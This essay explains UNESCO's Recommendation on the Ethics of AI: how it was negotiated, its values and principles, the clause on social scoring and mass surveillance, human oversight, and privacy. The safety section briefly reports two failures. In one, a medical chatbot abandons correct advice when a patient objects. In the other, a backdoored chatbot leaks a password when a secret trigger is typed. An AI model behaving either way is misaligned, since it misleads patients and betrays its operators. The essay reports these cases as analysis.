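# UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence: its values, principles and policy areas

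## What the Recommendation is and the four values it rests on

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is a set of international norms on how governments, companies and others should develop and use AI. UNESCO is the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Its General Conference, the assembly of its Member States, adopted the text in Paris on 23 November 2021 as a recommendation, not a treaty. It has 141 numbered paragraphs and contains four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas with lists of actions for governments.

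### Legal status and membership

A UNESCO recommendation is soft law, meaning that states agree to its norms without being legally obliged to follow them. A UNESCO convention binds the states that ratify it. The General Conference uses a recommendation to urge every Member State to put its norms into effect domestically, through legislation or other means that fit the state's constitutional practice. For the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, it added that Member States do so "on a voluntary basis".

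Those four words do not appear in UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which a group of independent experts finished that September. Russia proposed them during the 2021 negotiations, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021). Several states thought them unnecessary, since everyone already understood the text to be non-binding, but accepted them. The addition then helped the states that wanted firm language in the next paragraph, on the role of business. Delegates agreed not to weaken that paragraph much, partly because the voluntary character of the whole Recommendation was now in writing.

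The Recommendation is voluntary, but states remain bound by their other obligations under international law. For example, a state that has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights owes people a fair trial whether or not it applies the Recommendation. Paragraph 141 rules out any interpretation that would replace or alter such obligations.

Paragraph 4 addresses the Recommendation mainly to Member States, both as users and makers of AI and as the authorities that write the rules for it. It also offers ethical guidance to all "AI actors", meaning any person or organisation involved in at least one stage of a system's life cycle, which runs from research and design through use to disassembly. A programmer, a bank and somebody typing a question into a chatbot are therefore all AI actors.

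Michigan Public (2025) reported that UNESCO had 194 member states in July 2025. The United States was outside UNESCO in 2021 and followed the negotiations as an observer, without a vote on the result. It rejoined in July 2023 and gave notice two years later that it would leave again. The withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026, and the country remains a full member until then, according to Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025). The Recommendation therefore still applies to the United States in early December 2026. The withdrawal will change little legally, because the text is not binding, but UNESCO will lose a member that is home to many of the largest AI companies.

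### How the text came about

The General Conference ordered the work in November 2019. In March 2020 UNESCO's Director-General appointed 24 independent experts from all the organisation's regions. They met online because of the pandemic and produced a first version by early May. A public consultation from June to August drew more than 800 responses to an online questionnaire and about a thousand participants in meetings and workshops. It produced more than 50,000 comments, according to UNESCO's 2020 draft. The experts revised their text in a few weeks and dated the new draft 7 September 2020.

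Forty-eight Member States then sent written comments, which UNESCO's secretariat worked into the draft in January and February 2021. The first formal negotiating session, in April, got through only a small part of the text, so delegates held informal consultations before the second session in June. UNESCO's rapporteur recorded that these consultations took more than 40 hours over twelve days and dealt with over 300 amendments. Some differences between the 2020 draft and the adopted version therefore come from the secretariat's revision and others from the negotiations, and the rapporteur covered only the negotiations. For several revealing changes of wording, she names no state that asked for them.

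### Values, principles, policy areas

The three levels run from general to specific. Paragraph 10 of UNESCO's Recommendation describes values as "motivating ideals" on which the principles rest, and the principles state more concretely what the values require. Under paragraph 48, the policy actions put both into practice, mainly through measures that Member States adopt and get others to follow.

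| Values | Principles | Policy areas |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights and human dignity (13–16) | Proportionality and do no harm (25–26) | Ethical impact assessment (50–53) |
| Environment and ecosystem flourishing (17–18) | Safety and security (27) | Ethical governance and stewardship (54–70) |
| Diversity and inclusiveness (19–21) | Fairness and non-discrimination (28–30) | Data policy (71–77) |
| Peaceful, just and interconnected societies (22–24) | Sustainability (31) | Development and international cooperation (78–83) |
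| | Privacy and data protection (32–34) | Environment and ecosystems (84–86) |
| | Human oversight and determination (35–36) | Gender (87–93) |
| | Transparency and explainability (37–41) | Culture (94–100) |
| | Responsibility and accountability (42–43) | Education and research (101–111) |
| | Awareness and literacy (44–45) | Communication and information (112–115) |
| | Multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance (46–47) | Economy and labour (116–120) |
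| | | Health and social well-being (121–130) |

The columns are separate lists, and entries in the same row have no special connection, because the drafters did not assign each principle to one value. Privacy, for example, links all three levels. Paragraph 32 describes it as essential to human dignity, which is part of the first value. Under paragraph 72, Member States should protect it by law and press companies to assess how their systems affect it. Under paragraph 140, the text should be read as a whole, with its values and principles complementing one another, so a government that quotes one paragraph it likes and ignores the rest is misusing the Recommendation.

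Paragraph 2 of the Recommendation describes AI fairly loosely, as systems that can process data and information "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", typically with some reasoning, learning, perception, prediction, planning or control. It offers no single definition, on the ground that any definition would have to change with the technology. UNESCO's 2020 draft called these "technological systems". Delegates argued over whether to call them "socio-technological" instead, which would include the people and institutions around a machine as part of the system, and settled the matter by deleting the adjective.

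The Recommendation's description of AI is broad. It covers machine learning, search, scheduling and optimisation, so it seems to include a hospital program that draws up staff rotas. That is arguable, because the same paragraph mentions a capacity to learn, which a rota program may not have. This vagueness does little harm in a voluntary text and has kept the description from going out of date, but a parliament that wants to enforce these norms with fines will need a more precise definition.

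The verbs in UNESCO's Recommendation differ in strength. "Must" is rare and appears mostly where international law already imposes a duty. For example, AI actors must respect human rights (paragraph 16), and new national laws on AI must comply with a state's human rights obligations (paragraph 61). "Should" is the usual verb in the policy areas. Weaker wording includes "are encouraged to", which paragraph 56 uses for national AI strategies and certification schemes, and "may wish to consider", which paragraph 134 uses for monitoring bodies such as an ethics commission. Because the Recommendation is voluntary, "must" adds no new legal duty, but the choice of verb still mattered to governments. Paragraph 135 of the 2020 draft stated that states and everyone else concerned "must respect, promote and protect" the ethical principles, and the adopted version changed "must" to "should".

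### The four values

**Human rights and human dignity.** In paragraph 13, dignity means the equal worth of each individual, and it is the basis of human rights. Under paragraph 14, AI should not harm or subordinate any person or community at any stage of its life cycle, whether physically, economically, socially, politically, culturally or mentally. AI should also improve people's quality of life, which they may define for themselves as long as their definition violates nobody's rights. Under paragraph 15, a system that helps children, the old or the ill must never cause them to be treated as objects.

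The ban on economic harm is impossible to keep if taken literally. It would forbid a publisher from replacing its translators with software, because that harms them economically. Yet paragraph 118 asks governments to arrange a fair transition for workers whose jobs are at risk, which makes sense only if the drafters expected some of them to lose their jobs. A more workable reading is that economic harm should be justified and the people harmed should be helped, while violating human rights is never acceptable.

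Paragraph 13 also lists the grounds on which nobody's worth may be held lower, and negotiators had much trouble with this list. UNESCO's 2020 draft included "sexual orientation and gender identity", which the final text leaves out. The adopted list names race, colour, descent, gender, age, language, religion, political opinion, national, ethnic and social origin, economic or social condition of birth, and disability, and it closes with "any other grounds". A working group drew up this list during the April session, but the plenary did not approve it. Delegates returned to it in the informal consultations, accepted it for paragraphs 28 and 74, and then copied it into paragraphs 13 and 19. UNESCO's rapporteur did not say which states opposed the older wording or why.

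The closing phrase, "any other grounds", adds less than it seems to, because the experts' 2020 list was also open-ended and finished with "other status". The negotiators added race and colour, which the experts had left out, but removed the explicit mention of gay and transgender people. A government that wants to protect these groups can still rely on "any other grounds", while one that does not can point out that the negotiators knowingly removed the mention.

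**Environment and ecosystem flourishing.** Paragraph 17 calls for people to recognise, protect and promote the flourishing of ecosystems throughout the life cycle of AI, because without a living environment neither humanity nor other living beings could enjoy the benefits of AI. Under paragraph 18, everyone involved must comply with applicable environmental law and should reduce the environmental impact of their systems, including their carbon footprint. Neither paragraph sets a numerical target or limit, so a company that doubles its total electricity use while using less for each computation could claim to honour the value, and its critics could dispute that. The policy area on the environment sets out more specific duties.

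**Diversity and inclusiveness.** UNESCO's Recommendation calls for the active participation of all individuals and groups, on the same list of grounds. Paragraph 20 says that nobody should restrict people's range of lifestyles, beliefs and opinions, and it expressly includes "the optional use of AI systems" among the protected choices. A welfare office that accepts applications only through a chatbot would restrict that choice, even if the chatbot worked well. Paragraph 21 concerns countries that lack infrastructure, skills or laws, particularly poorer ones. Others should help them overcome the lack and "never take advantage of" it, which counts against a firm that tries out a risky product in a country because it has no data protection authority. The 2020 draft of this value also called for monitoring and addressing "any homogenizing tendency", the risk that AI makes cultures more alike,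 but that sentence was removed.

**Peaceful, just and interconnected societies.** The experts had called this value "living in harmony and peace". Their paragraph 23 described a search for "non-conflictual" relations and a tendency "towards consensus with others". The adopted text drops harmony and consensus, adds justice to the title, and describes a tendency towards "care for others" instead. Paragraph 24 also gained a reference to freedom and autonomous decision-making, which AI should not undermine. UNESCO's rapporteur gave no reason for the new title, but the change is substantive, because a government could cite a duty of harmony against a strike or a protest march much more easily than a duty of justice.

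Paragraph 23, the strangest in the document, describes every human as part of a greater whole that thrives when all its parts can thrive, and calls for "an organic, immediate, uncalculated bond of solidarity". When the United Kingdom asked where this came from, the answer was Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person becomes a person through other people. The rapporteur's report quotes the formula "I am, because we are". The word Ubuntu never appears in the Recommendation, so a reader who does not know the background may take the passage for decoration.

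No regulator could test for an uncalculated bond, but paragraph 24 is easier to apply because it lists what AI should not do: segregate people, treat them as objects, endanger their safety or turn groups against each other. A social media feed that holds users' attention by showing each community the worst of its neighbours is a fairly clear breach. Political advertising is harder to judge because honest election campaigns also divide people.

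### When the values pull apart

The values will sometimes conflict. Paragraph 11 of the adopted version states that there "may be tensions" and calls for assessing the particular context, guided by proportionality (a measure should suit its aim and go no further than the aim needs) and in compliance with human rights. Any limit on a human right needs a lawful basis and must be reasonable, necessary, proportionate and consistent with the state's international obligations. UNESCO's 2020 draft had described "inevitable trade-offs" between values and principles. It stated that people would have to set priorities case by case, but "without compromising other principles or values in the process", which was close to a contradiction because a trade-off requires something to give way.

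Suppose a city proposes to track residents' mobile phones to predict where flood victims will need rescue. The tracking could improve safety but would intrude on privacy. Privacy is a human right, so the strict part of the rule applies. The city needs a law that permits the tracking, and it must consider whether it needs data on individual movements. If hourly head counts for each district would guide the rescue boats just as well, tracking named people is unnecessary and fails the test.

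UNESCO's Recommendation places human rights above everything else but does not rank the rest, so the rule gives much less help where no human right is at stake. For example, training a language model for a small endangered language serves diversity, but it uses a lot of electricity, which counts against it under the environmental value. For such conflicts, paragraph 11 recommends consultation with the people concerned, ethical deliberation and an impact assessment, but it does not specify who makes the final decision.

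### Ethics or human rights law?

Critics noticed that this hierarchy was weaker in the earlier drafts. Global Partners Digital (GPD), an organisation that works on human rights in technology policy, welcomed a global text but called the choice of an ethical approach disappointing. GPD argued in *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), published that April, that human rights law already covers most of the harm AI does to people, including discrimination and loss of privacy, and has a global standing that no new ethical framework could match. Writing a separate ethics for AI suggests that the law is inadequate, which some governments would welcome because ethical principles are easier to bend than treaties.

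GPD also objected that the draft did not properly define "ethics", "ethical values", "quality of life" or "just" societies, so each state could interpret these terms as it liked. The draft listed around 100 policy recommendations in no order of priority, which gave human oversight no more prominence than advice to museums.

The experts thought ethics adds something the law lacks. Under the preamble to UNESCO's 2020 draft, ethical values were to guide policy where legal norms were unclear or had not caught up with the technology. The experts had a point, because human rights treaties protect people, and an ecosystem has a claim under them only through the people who depend on it. But some governments shared GPD's worry that ethics might supplant human rights. UNESCO's rapporteur noted that these governments insisted in the negotiations that human rights law rank first and ethical values serve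 as guidance.

Much of the final text reflects this, and it contains many more references to international human rights law. Paragraph 141 of the 2020 draft only withheld approval from acts contrary to human rights, dignity and concern for the environment. The adopted version also protects states' existing legal obligations. Paragraph 65, on local customs and religious traditions, was the most contested. The 2020 wording asked governments to keep the conduct of AI actors consistent with human rights law while showing "awareness and respect" for such customs, but did not specify which should prevail if they conflicted. The adopted wording asks governments to take customs into full consideration "with due regard to the precedence and universality of human rights". Iran and Russia tried to remove the reference to precedence, and Russia also wanted to remove the reference to customs, but the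 other states kept both. Under paragraph 65, an employer whose hiring software screens out women cannot justify this by citing a local custom that keeps them from certain jobs.

GPD reviewed the finished text in August 2021 in a second commentary with the same main title, *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021). It found the text more clearly grounded in human rights law and welcomed the new language against social scoring and mass surveillance. The critics thus got most of what they asked for on the ranking of law and ethics, but very little on definitions. The undefined terms remained, and only "quality of life" came with a limit, set in paragraph 14 to protect other people's rights.

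The approach that GPD preferred has since advanced a little. On 6 October 2026 the UN Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15 without a vote, its first detailed resolution devoted only to the effects of AI on human rights. It reaffirms that international law applies to the design, use and governance of AI, and calls on states to consider human rights when they write their own AI rules. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, the law professor Yuval Shany considers it a welcome step that falls short in several ways. The resolution's preamble lists UNESCO's Recommendation among the sources of human rights standards for AI, next to the two international covenants on human rights. The Council thus treated the Recommendation as a supplement to human rights law, the role its negotiators had tried to give it in 2021.

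## Proportionality, human oversight, and the rejection of social scoring and mass surveillance

The first of the ten principles in UNESCO's Recommendation, "proportionality and do no harm", sets a test for anyone who wants to use AI. Paragraph 25 starts by recognizing that AI does not necessarily benefit people or ecosystems. Nothing done in a system's life cycle "shall exceed what is necessary to achieve legitimate aims", which is unusually firm wording for this text. Where harm is possible, the Recommendation calls for a risk assessment and preventive measures.

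Under paragraph 26, users of AI have to justify the method they choose. It should be appropriate and proportional to a legitimate aim, suit the context, and rest on "rigorous scientific foundations". It should not infringe the Recommendation's values, and its use must not violate human rights. A human should make the final decision where the outcome is hard to reverse or may be a matter of life and death.

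The experts' 2020 draft asked people to justify only "the choice of an AI method", which assumes they will use AI. The adopted version also covers "the choice to use AI systems". Paragraph 57 likewise says public authorities should assess whether AI is appropriate at all, then which method to use, then whether the system would violate the state's human rights obligations. If it would, they should prohibit its use. The 2020 draft asked for such an assessment but did not mention prohibition.

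The test's three conditions in paragraph 26 concern only the AI method and omit any comparison with doing the job without AI. That comparison has to come from the word "necessary" in paragraph 25, because nobody can judge whether a system exceeds what is necessary without knowing what a simpler tool would achieve.

### The test applied to welfare fraud

Suppose a welfare office pays housing benefit to 100,000 households and believes 2,000 of them are cheating. It wants a model that flags likely fraud.

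To decide whether AI is justified at all, the office should first find out how people cheat. If most of them hide wages, it can compare claims with payroll records and doesn't need machine learning. AI is easier to justify for fraud that this comparison misses, such as when a landlord and a friend invent a tenancy.

The method should be proportionate to a legitimate aim. Protecting public money is a legitimate aim, but scaring eligible people out of claiming is not. Suppose the model screens 100,000 households, 2,000 of which are cheating, and it catches 70% of the cheats and wrongly flags 5% of the honest households. It then produces 1,400 correct flags and 4,900 wrong ones, so 78% of the flagged households are honest. If a flag only means that a caseworker rereads the file, this may be acceptable, since the same number of files picked at random would turn up about 126 cheats. If a flag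 stops the payments, the harm is far out of proportion to the aim, because 4,900 honest households may be unable to pay their rent.

The Recommendation says the system "must" respect human rights, so the office cannot use the money it saves to justify a violation. A model that relies on nationality, or on postcodes that stand in for nationality, may treat equally honest families differently. In February 2020, a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a real system for detecting welfare fraud, because the law behind it intruded too far on private life and made the system too hard to check.

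The AI method should suit its context and rest on sound science. The office's records of past fraud cover only the households that investigators checked. If they mostly checked single mothers, the model will learn to associate single mothers with fraud. The office can test for this bias by investigating a random sample of households, whether or not the model flagged them. A model trained under another country's benefit rules would probably not suit the context, and software said to detect lies in a claimant's voice would lack a sound scientific basis.

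Finally, an eviction is hard to reverse, so a person should decide before any payment stops. Paragraph 62 also lists welfare among the sensitive uses whose social and economic impact states should have oversight authorities monitor. The office could therefore defend a model that sorts files for caseworkers, uses only housing and income data, and undergoes regular random checks, but not one that suspends payments by itself. The test is less helpful for systems between these two, because it sets no limit on the number of wrong flags, and two conscientious officials could disagree about whether 4,900 is too many.

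### The sentence on social scoring and mass surveillance

Paragraph 26 ends with the best-known sentence in the Recommendation: AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". The sentence is missing from the 2020 draft, and delegates probably added it between 30 April and 25 June 2021. On 30 April, GPD reviewed the draft then under negotiation, quoting the old life-and-death wording from paragraph 26 without mentioning social scoring. UNESCO's *Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021), which delegates approved on 25 June, contains the sentence in its final form. The informal consultations, which began at paragraph 26, took place between those two dates.

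UNESCO's rapporteur does not say which state proposed the sentence, although she names the states behind much smaller changes. Germany and Italy reportedly proposed it with China in mind. According to a briefing by Japan's communications ministry (総務省, *UNESCOのAI倫理勧告*, 2022), Russia, China and others raised further technical amendments at the General Conference that November, but the substance did not change.

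UNESCO's announcement, quoted by the technology news site ITWeb, said the Recommendation "explicitly bans" AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, a stronger claim than the text supports. UN News (2021) repeated it. Gabriela Ramos, the UNESCO official responsible for the text, explained in the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* that such technologies are invasive and infringe human rights.

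Paragraph 26 of the Recommendation explicitly names social scoring and mass surveillance, but "bans" is too strong a word for what it does. Member States apply the Recommendation voluntarily, and the sentence on these uses has "should", although the same paragraph has "must" for human rights. The Recommendation doesn't define either term, so a government can deny that its own system is social scoring or mass surveillance, and no authority can punish it if it is wrong. GPD's August 2021 description of the text as calling for the prohibition of such systems is more accurate.

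The sentence on social scoring and mass surveillance also begins awkwardly, with "In particular". The sentence before it is about leaving final decisions to humans, and social scoring is not an example of that. If the phrase refers back to proportionality and human rights, a government could argue that a surveillance programme with good safeguards meets those requirements and is therefore allowed. If the sentence stands alone, such a programme is ruled out whatever its safeguards. The stricter reading fits the wording better because the sentence contains no exception. Under that reading, campaigners can also quote the sentence against any government that accepted it.

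The news agency IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) reported that the members included countries known to use AI for mass surveillance, often against minorities and dissidents. It did not name the countries, and UNESCO officials acknowledged only that there had been "difficult conversations". The South China Morning Post cited a ranking by the British firm Comparitech in which 16 of the 20 most surveilled cities were Chinese. According to the newsletter Trivium China's *Isn't it AIronic* (2021), English-language media "scoffed" when China signed.

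The scoffing was fair about mass surveillance but partly mistaken about social scoring, because China has no score that ranks every citizen. *China's social credit score*, written by Brussee for the research institute MERICS, describes a fragmented system that is barely digitalised and deals mainly with businesses. Some cities tried scoring residents. Suining reportedly deducted points for petitioning the government, and Rongcheng planned to deduct them for jaywalking. By 2019 the central authorities had ruled that scores could not be used to punish people, and the surviving schemes offer only rewards. China also keeps a court blacklist that bars people who evade judgments from flights and fast trains, but a blacklist is not obviously a score. China could therefore accept the sentence without giving up much. The missing definition probably made agreement easier for everyone, since each government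 could assume that the sentence did not apply to it.

### Hard cases, and the EU's binding version

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, a binding law, has prohibited certain uses of AI since February 2025 and offers one definition of social scoring. It covers systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. Such a system is illegal if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate, or that occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from. The European Commission's first proposal, in 2021, covered only public authorities that rated people's "trustworthiness". The final law dropped that word and extended the prohibition to companies.

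Credit scores show why social scoring needs a definition. A bank that charges people more because they repaid past loans unreliably is practising social scoring in a broad sense, since it treats them according to their behaviour, but hardly any delegate can have wanted to abolish this. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 leave ordinary credit scoring, based on income and debts, outside the prohibition. A lender that marks people down for their friends on social media is a harder case, because such data may predict repayment. Whether social media and lending are "unrelated" contexts is then a matter of degree, which the guidelines leave to case-by-case assessment.

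The guidelines also bar agencies from scoring a welfare claimant's fraud risk using facts with no apparent relevance to fraud, such as a spouse's nationality or the claimant's behaviour on social media, but allow them to use relevant data that they collected lawfully. The welfare office above would probably stay within the law if it used only income and housing data. The Recommendation's sentence on social scoring does not resolve the office's case, but the rest of paragraph 26 provides a fairly good answer.

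Live face recognition cameras in a railway station might compare every passing face with a list of wanted people. This fits the usual meaning of mass surveillance because it scans people whom the police don't suspect of anything, even if the police are looking only for people on the list and delete all other faces at once. Taken literally, paragraph 26 rules it out even when the police are searching for a kidnapped child.

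Article 5 prohibits live face recognition by police in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to act against a specific and imminent threat to life or a real threat of a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in certain serious crimes. National law must permit the practice, and a court or independent authority must approve each use beforehand, except in urgent cases. The drawback of these exceptions is that the cameras must already be in place before anyone goes missing, and a later government may use them for something else. But Article 5 is specific enough for a police chief to work out what she may do, which paragraph 26 is not.

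In bulk interception, an intelligence agency copies the traffic on a cable and uses software to pick out messages of interest. It is the clearest example of mass surveillance, and several democracies had laws permitting it when they accepted the Recommendation. In May 2021, during the negotiations, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that bulk interception can be compatible with human rights if there are safeguards at every stage, although it found British and Swedish safeguards inadequate. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the Recommendation does not exempt systems used exclusively for national security, but this is the area where governments are least likely to follow it.

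The other large difference is punishment. A company that breaks Article 5 risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each EU country decides how far to fine its own public authorities, which weakens the threat against state scoring. No fine under Article 5 appears to have been publicly reported by early December 2026. Lawmakers have kept adding to the article. A ban on "nudification", the making of realistic sexual images of people without their consent, began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It carries the same maximum fine (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). To add a similar ban to the Recommendation, UNESCO's Member States would have to negotiate a new text, which would still be voluntary.

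### Human oversight and legal personality

Paragraph 35 asks Member States to ensure that people can always trace ethical and legal responsibility for any stage of an AI system's life cycle to a human being or an existing legal entity, such as a company. If a family loses its home because of an error by the fraud model, the welfare office cannot blame the computer. Oversight includes both monitoring by individuals and "inclusive public oversight", which could mean a parliamentary committee or an audit office.

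Under paragraph 36, people may hand control to AI in limited contexts, but the decision and the responsibility remain theirs. In their 2020 draft, the experts wrote that humans would sometimes "have to rely" on AI. The adopted version changed this to "choose to rely", which makes it harder for an official to claim there was no alternative.

The adopted version also added that, "as a rule", "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI ...". The qualification is necessary because a driverless car may have to brake for a child when waiting for a human decision could kill the child. In such cases people decide earlier, when they approve the car and choose to ride in it. Paragraph 26 lacks the qualification and calls for a final human determination wherever life and death may be involved, so the two paragraphs make sense only if read together.

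Autonomous weapons are an obvious application of the rule, but the drafters were reluctant to address them. Paragraph 2 of the 2020 draft included "weaponization" in its list of ethical issues, but the adopted version lists "security and policing" and "dual use" instead.

In April 2021, GPD objected that the threshold was too narrow because it required final human determination only in life and death decisions. GPD wanted it wherever AI decisions seriously affect a person's human rights, such as in the sentencing of an offender. The June text was closer to this request because paragraph 26 also covered decisions that are irreversible or difficult to reverse, which could include prison sentences. In August, GPD still found the wording too weak and asked for human determination and oversight wherever an AI decision may have legal effects or serious consequences for human rights.

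GPD was right about serious consequences, because even if a wrongly refused asylum claim is reversed on paper, the applicant may already have been deported. "Legal effects" goes too far if it means that a person must make every decision that has them. A welfare office that approves 500 straightforward claims a day makes 500 decisions with legal effects, and an employee who just clicks "confirm" on each one provides no real oversight. She would do more good by reviewing the refusals.

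Under paragraph 68 of the Recommendation, ultimate responsibility must also always lie with natural or legal persons, and AI systems "should not be given legal personality themselves". Legal personality is the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and companies have it as well as people. The second rule is needed because an AI system with legal personality would count as a legal person under the first. Its makers could then pass the blame to it, leaving victims to sue a program that might own nothing.

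This provision was already in the 2020 draft, and delegates kept it by strong consensus. Japan put on record that the discussion should stay open, since there is no international consensus and the question may become relevant later. That is a reasonable point about future law, but it is no reason to change the rule now. A state could in theory require an AI system to hold insurance before it became a legal person, but the insurance would compensate victims just as well if the company that runs the system had to buy it.

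### Who decides on a diagnosis?

The strictest rule on oversight is in the policy area on health. Under paragraph 123(e), governments regulating medical AI should ensure that the final decision on diagnosis and treatment is "taken always by humans", while acknowledging that AI can assist. This wording allows no exceptions, unlike "as a rule" in paragraph 36.

The evidence has changed a good deal since 2021. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports the results of a study that Microsoft published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. The AI also did better on more typical emergency cases, where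 the figures were 80% and 47%.

In 100 of the very hard cases, the AI would miss 17 and the physicians 64. If a doctor makes the final decision and trusts her own judgement over the AI's, some patients will get the wrong diagnosis because of a rule meant to protect them. The rule could do even more harm where there is no doctor. A village clinic run by one health worker may have to choose between an AI's diagnosis and none, and a health worker who formally "decides" by copying the AI's answer adds little. The rule is also in tension with paragraph 121, under which governments should try to use effective AI to improve health and protect the right to life.

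There is still a case for keeping it. Simulated patients do not conceal their drinking or forget which pills they take, as real patients may. Paragraph 35 also requires that someone answer for mistakes, and a doctor who had no say in a decision is poorly placed to do so. The study compares the AI with physicians, but under paragraph 123(e) the physician would have seen the AI's answer. Such a physician might do better than either alone, if she catches the AI's errors more often than she wrongly overrules it.

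The rule makes most sense for treatment. Whether to have an operation that may add two years of life but will mean months in hospital depends on what the patient wants, however accurate the system is. The paragraph requires the decision to be made by "humans", who need not be doctors, so the patient's own choice satisfies it. But a diagnosis is a finding of fact, and either the doctor or the system is right more often, so requiring that humans "always" decide is too strong. Governments would do better to require doctors who overrule a proven system to record their reasons, and then to count how often those doctors were right.

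## Safety, fairness, privacy, transparency, accountability and shared governance

### Safety and security

Paragraph 27 of UNESCO's Recommendation calls on AI actors to prevent and eliminate safety risks ("unwanted harms") and security risks ("vulnerabilities to attack") throughout a system's life cycle. Prevention matters even when people oversee the system, because a doctor, for example, may not catch all of a medical AI's mistakes.

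Safety and security need different tests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, gives an example of each kind of failure. In the safety failure, a medical chatbot advises a patient who fainted to go to hospital, but gives in when the patient objects that it was probably just stress. Nobody attacked the chatbot. In the security failure, a chatbot reveals an administrator's password when a secret trigger comes before the request. A test with ordinary questions would miss this, because the chatbot behaves normally until somebody types the trigger.

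Paragraph 27 has only two sentences. The second says that safety and security will come from better access to good data. Better data may improve a chatbot's medical advice, but it will not stop anyone from tampering with the model after training. The paragraph also calls for risks to be "eliminated", a word that was not in the 2020 draft. This is unrealistic because any AI system in use carries some risk.

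Paragraph 64, in the policy area on governance, is more useful because it recommends that states and international organisations develop standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", so that inspectors can determine objectively whether a system complies. For a medical chatbot, such a standard could limit how often the chatbot may change correct advice because a patient objects, and set how many hours a hired attacker gets to look for vulnerabilities. The Recommendation leaves these figures to the bodies that write the standards.

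### Fairness

Under paragraphs 28 to 30, fairness means that AI should not discriminate and that its benefits should reach everyone. A speech recognition program that works only in English may treat all its users alike, but it does not benefit a farmer who speaks only Hausa. Paragraph 28 therefore calls for access that takes account of language, age, disability and culture.

UNESCO's 2020 draft called for AI actors to make "all efforts" to avoid bias. The final text weakened this to "all reasonable efforts", but in exchange it strengthened the "possibility" of a remedy for discrimination to an "effective remedy". The trade benefits someone whom a biased program has turned down for a job, because a remedy is more useful to her than a company's efforts.

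The wording on sharing AI's benefits became weaker. In the 2020 draft, the most technologically advanced countries had an "obligation of solidarity" with the least advanced, and in the adopted version they have a "responsibility". A poorer country seeking money or technology could have made a stronger case with "obligation", though neither version specifies how much the advanced countries should give.

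*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that only 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access, while the United States has almost half of the world's data centres. If an American company made its best model free everywhere, nearly three quarters of people in low-income countries still could not use it. They need cables, electricity and schools, which is a good reason to place the responsibility on countries as well as companies. But this responsibility has no set amount or deadline, so a rich country could claim to have met it by donating a few hundred computers.

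Progress on this is also hard to measure. The Global Index on Responsible AI compares how countries govern the technology. In *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology*, Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) match the index's indicators to UNESCO's principles and policy areas. They list an indicator for fairness and non-discrimination within a country, but none for the policy area on development and international cooperation.

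### Privacy and data

The experts called their principle "Privacy", and the adopted title adds "Data Protection". Privacy is freedom from intrusion into one's life, while data protection is the set of rules on how organisations collect, use and store personal data. A supermarket that gets its customers' consent and stores their data securely can still intrude on a woman's privacy by working out from her shopping that she is pregnant. The privacy impact assessments in paragraphs 34 and 72 should therefore cover a system's wider social effects as well as its data security.

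Delegates disagreed about calling privacy a right. Some wanted to recognise only the rights listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. The others kept the word "right". According to UNESCO's rapporteur, however, the United Kingdom and Singapore stated for the record that they would have preferred the Declaration's wording, which protects people from "arbitrary interference" with their privacy. That wording is narrower, because a government can argue that its interference is not arbitrary. The practical difference is small, since the Recommendation already allows proportionate limits on human rights.

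The data policy area, in paragraphs 71 to 77, sets out what governments should do. Several protections became weaker after 2020. The "right to erasure" of personal data became an "ability" to erase it, with exceptions that comply with international law. The list of sensitive data, which needs special security, lost trade union membership and sexual life but gained race, colour and a closing reference to "any other characteristics".

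Erasure is especially difficult with language models. If a court acquits a man of fraud and he asks an AI company to erase the accusation, he has a strong case, because data on criminal proceedings is on the sensitive list. The company can delete the old newspaper articles from its training data, but a model that has already learned from them may go on repeating the accusation. Researchers can edit what a model has learned, and Barez and colleagues report that recent methods do much less damage to its other abilities than early ones did. But methods that remove a concept may leave traces that certain prompts bring out, with no sign that the removal has failed. Retraining the model without the articles would work, but it costs far too much to do for every request. For now, the company can honestly promise only to suppress the accusation, not to erase it. The exceptions in paragraph 73 do not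 clearly excuse this, because they concern international law and not technical difficulty.

Under paragraph 75, governments should also promote open data, for example through public repositories of taxpayer-funded data and source code. Russia and Iran wanted to add a reference to domestic legislation. A large majority refused because everyone understood that each country's laws would still apply, and Russia then had its concern noted. Privacy is the more serious difficulty with open data. Hospital records without names may still identify the only person in a small town with a rare disease. The hospital could publish totals, or place the records in a data trust, where trustees decide which researchers may see them. Paragraph 75 mentions data trusts as one way to share data safely.

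### Transparency and reasons

Transparency means giving people information about an AI system, such as when an organisation uses it, how it was built and which safety measures it has. Explainability means that people can understand how the system reached its result. A company could publish all of a language model's code and training data and still be unable to explain how the model produced any particular answer.

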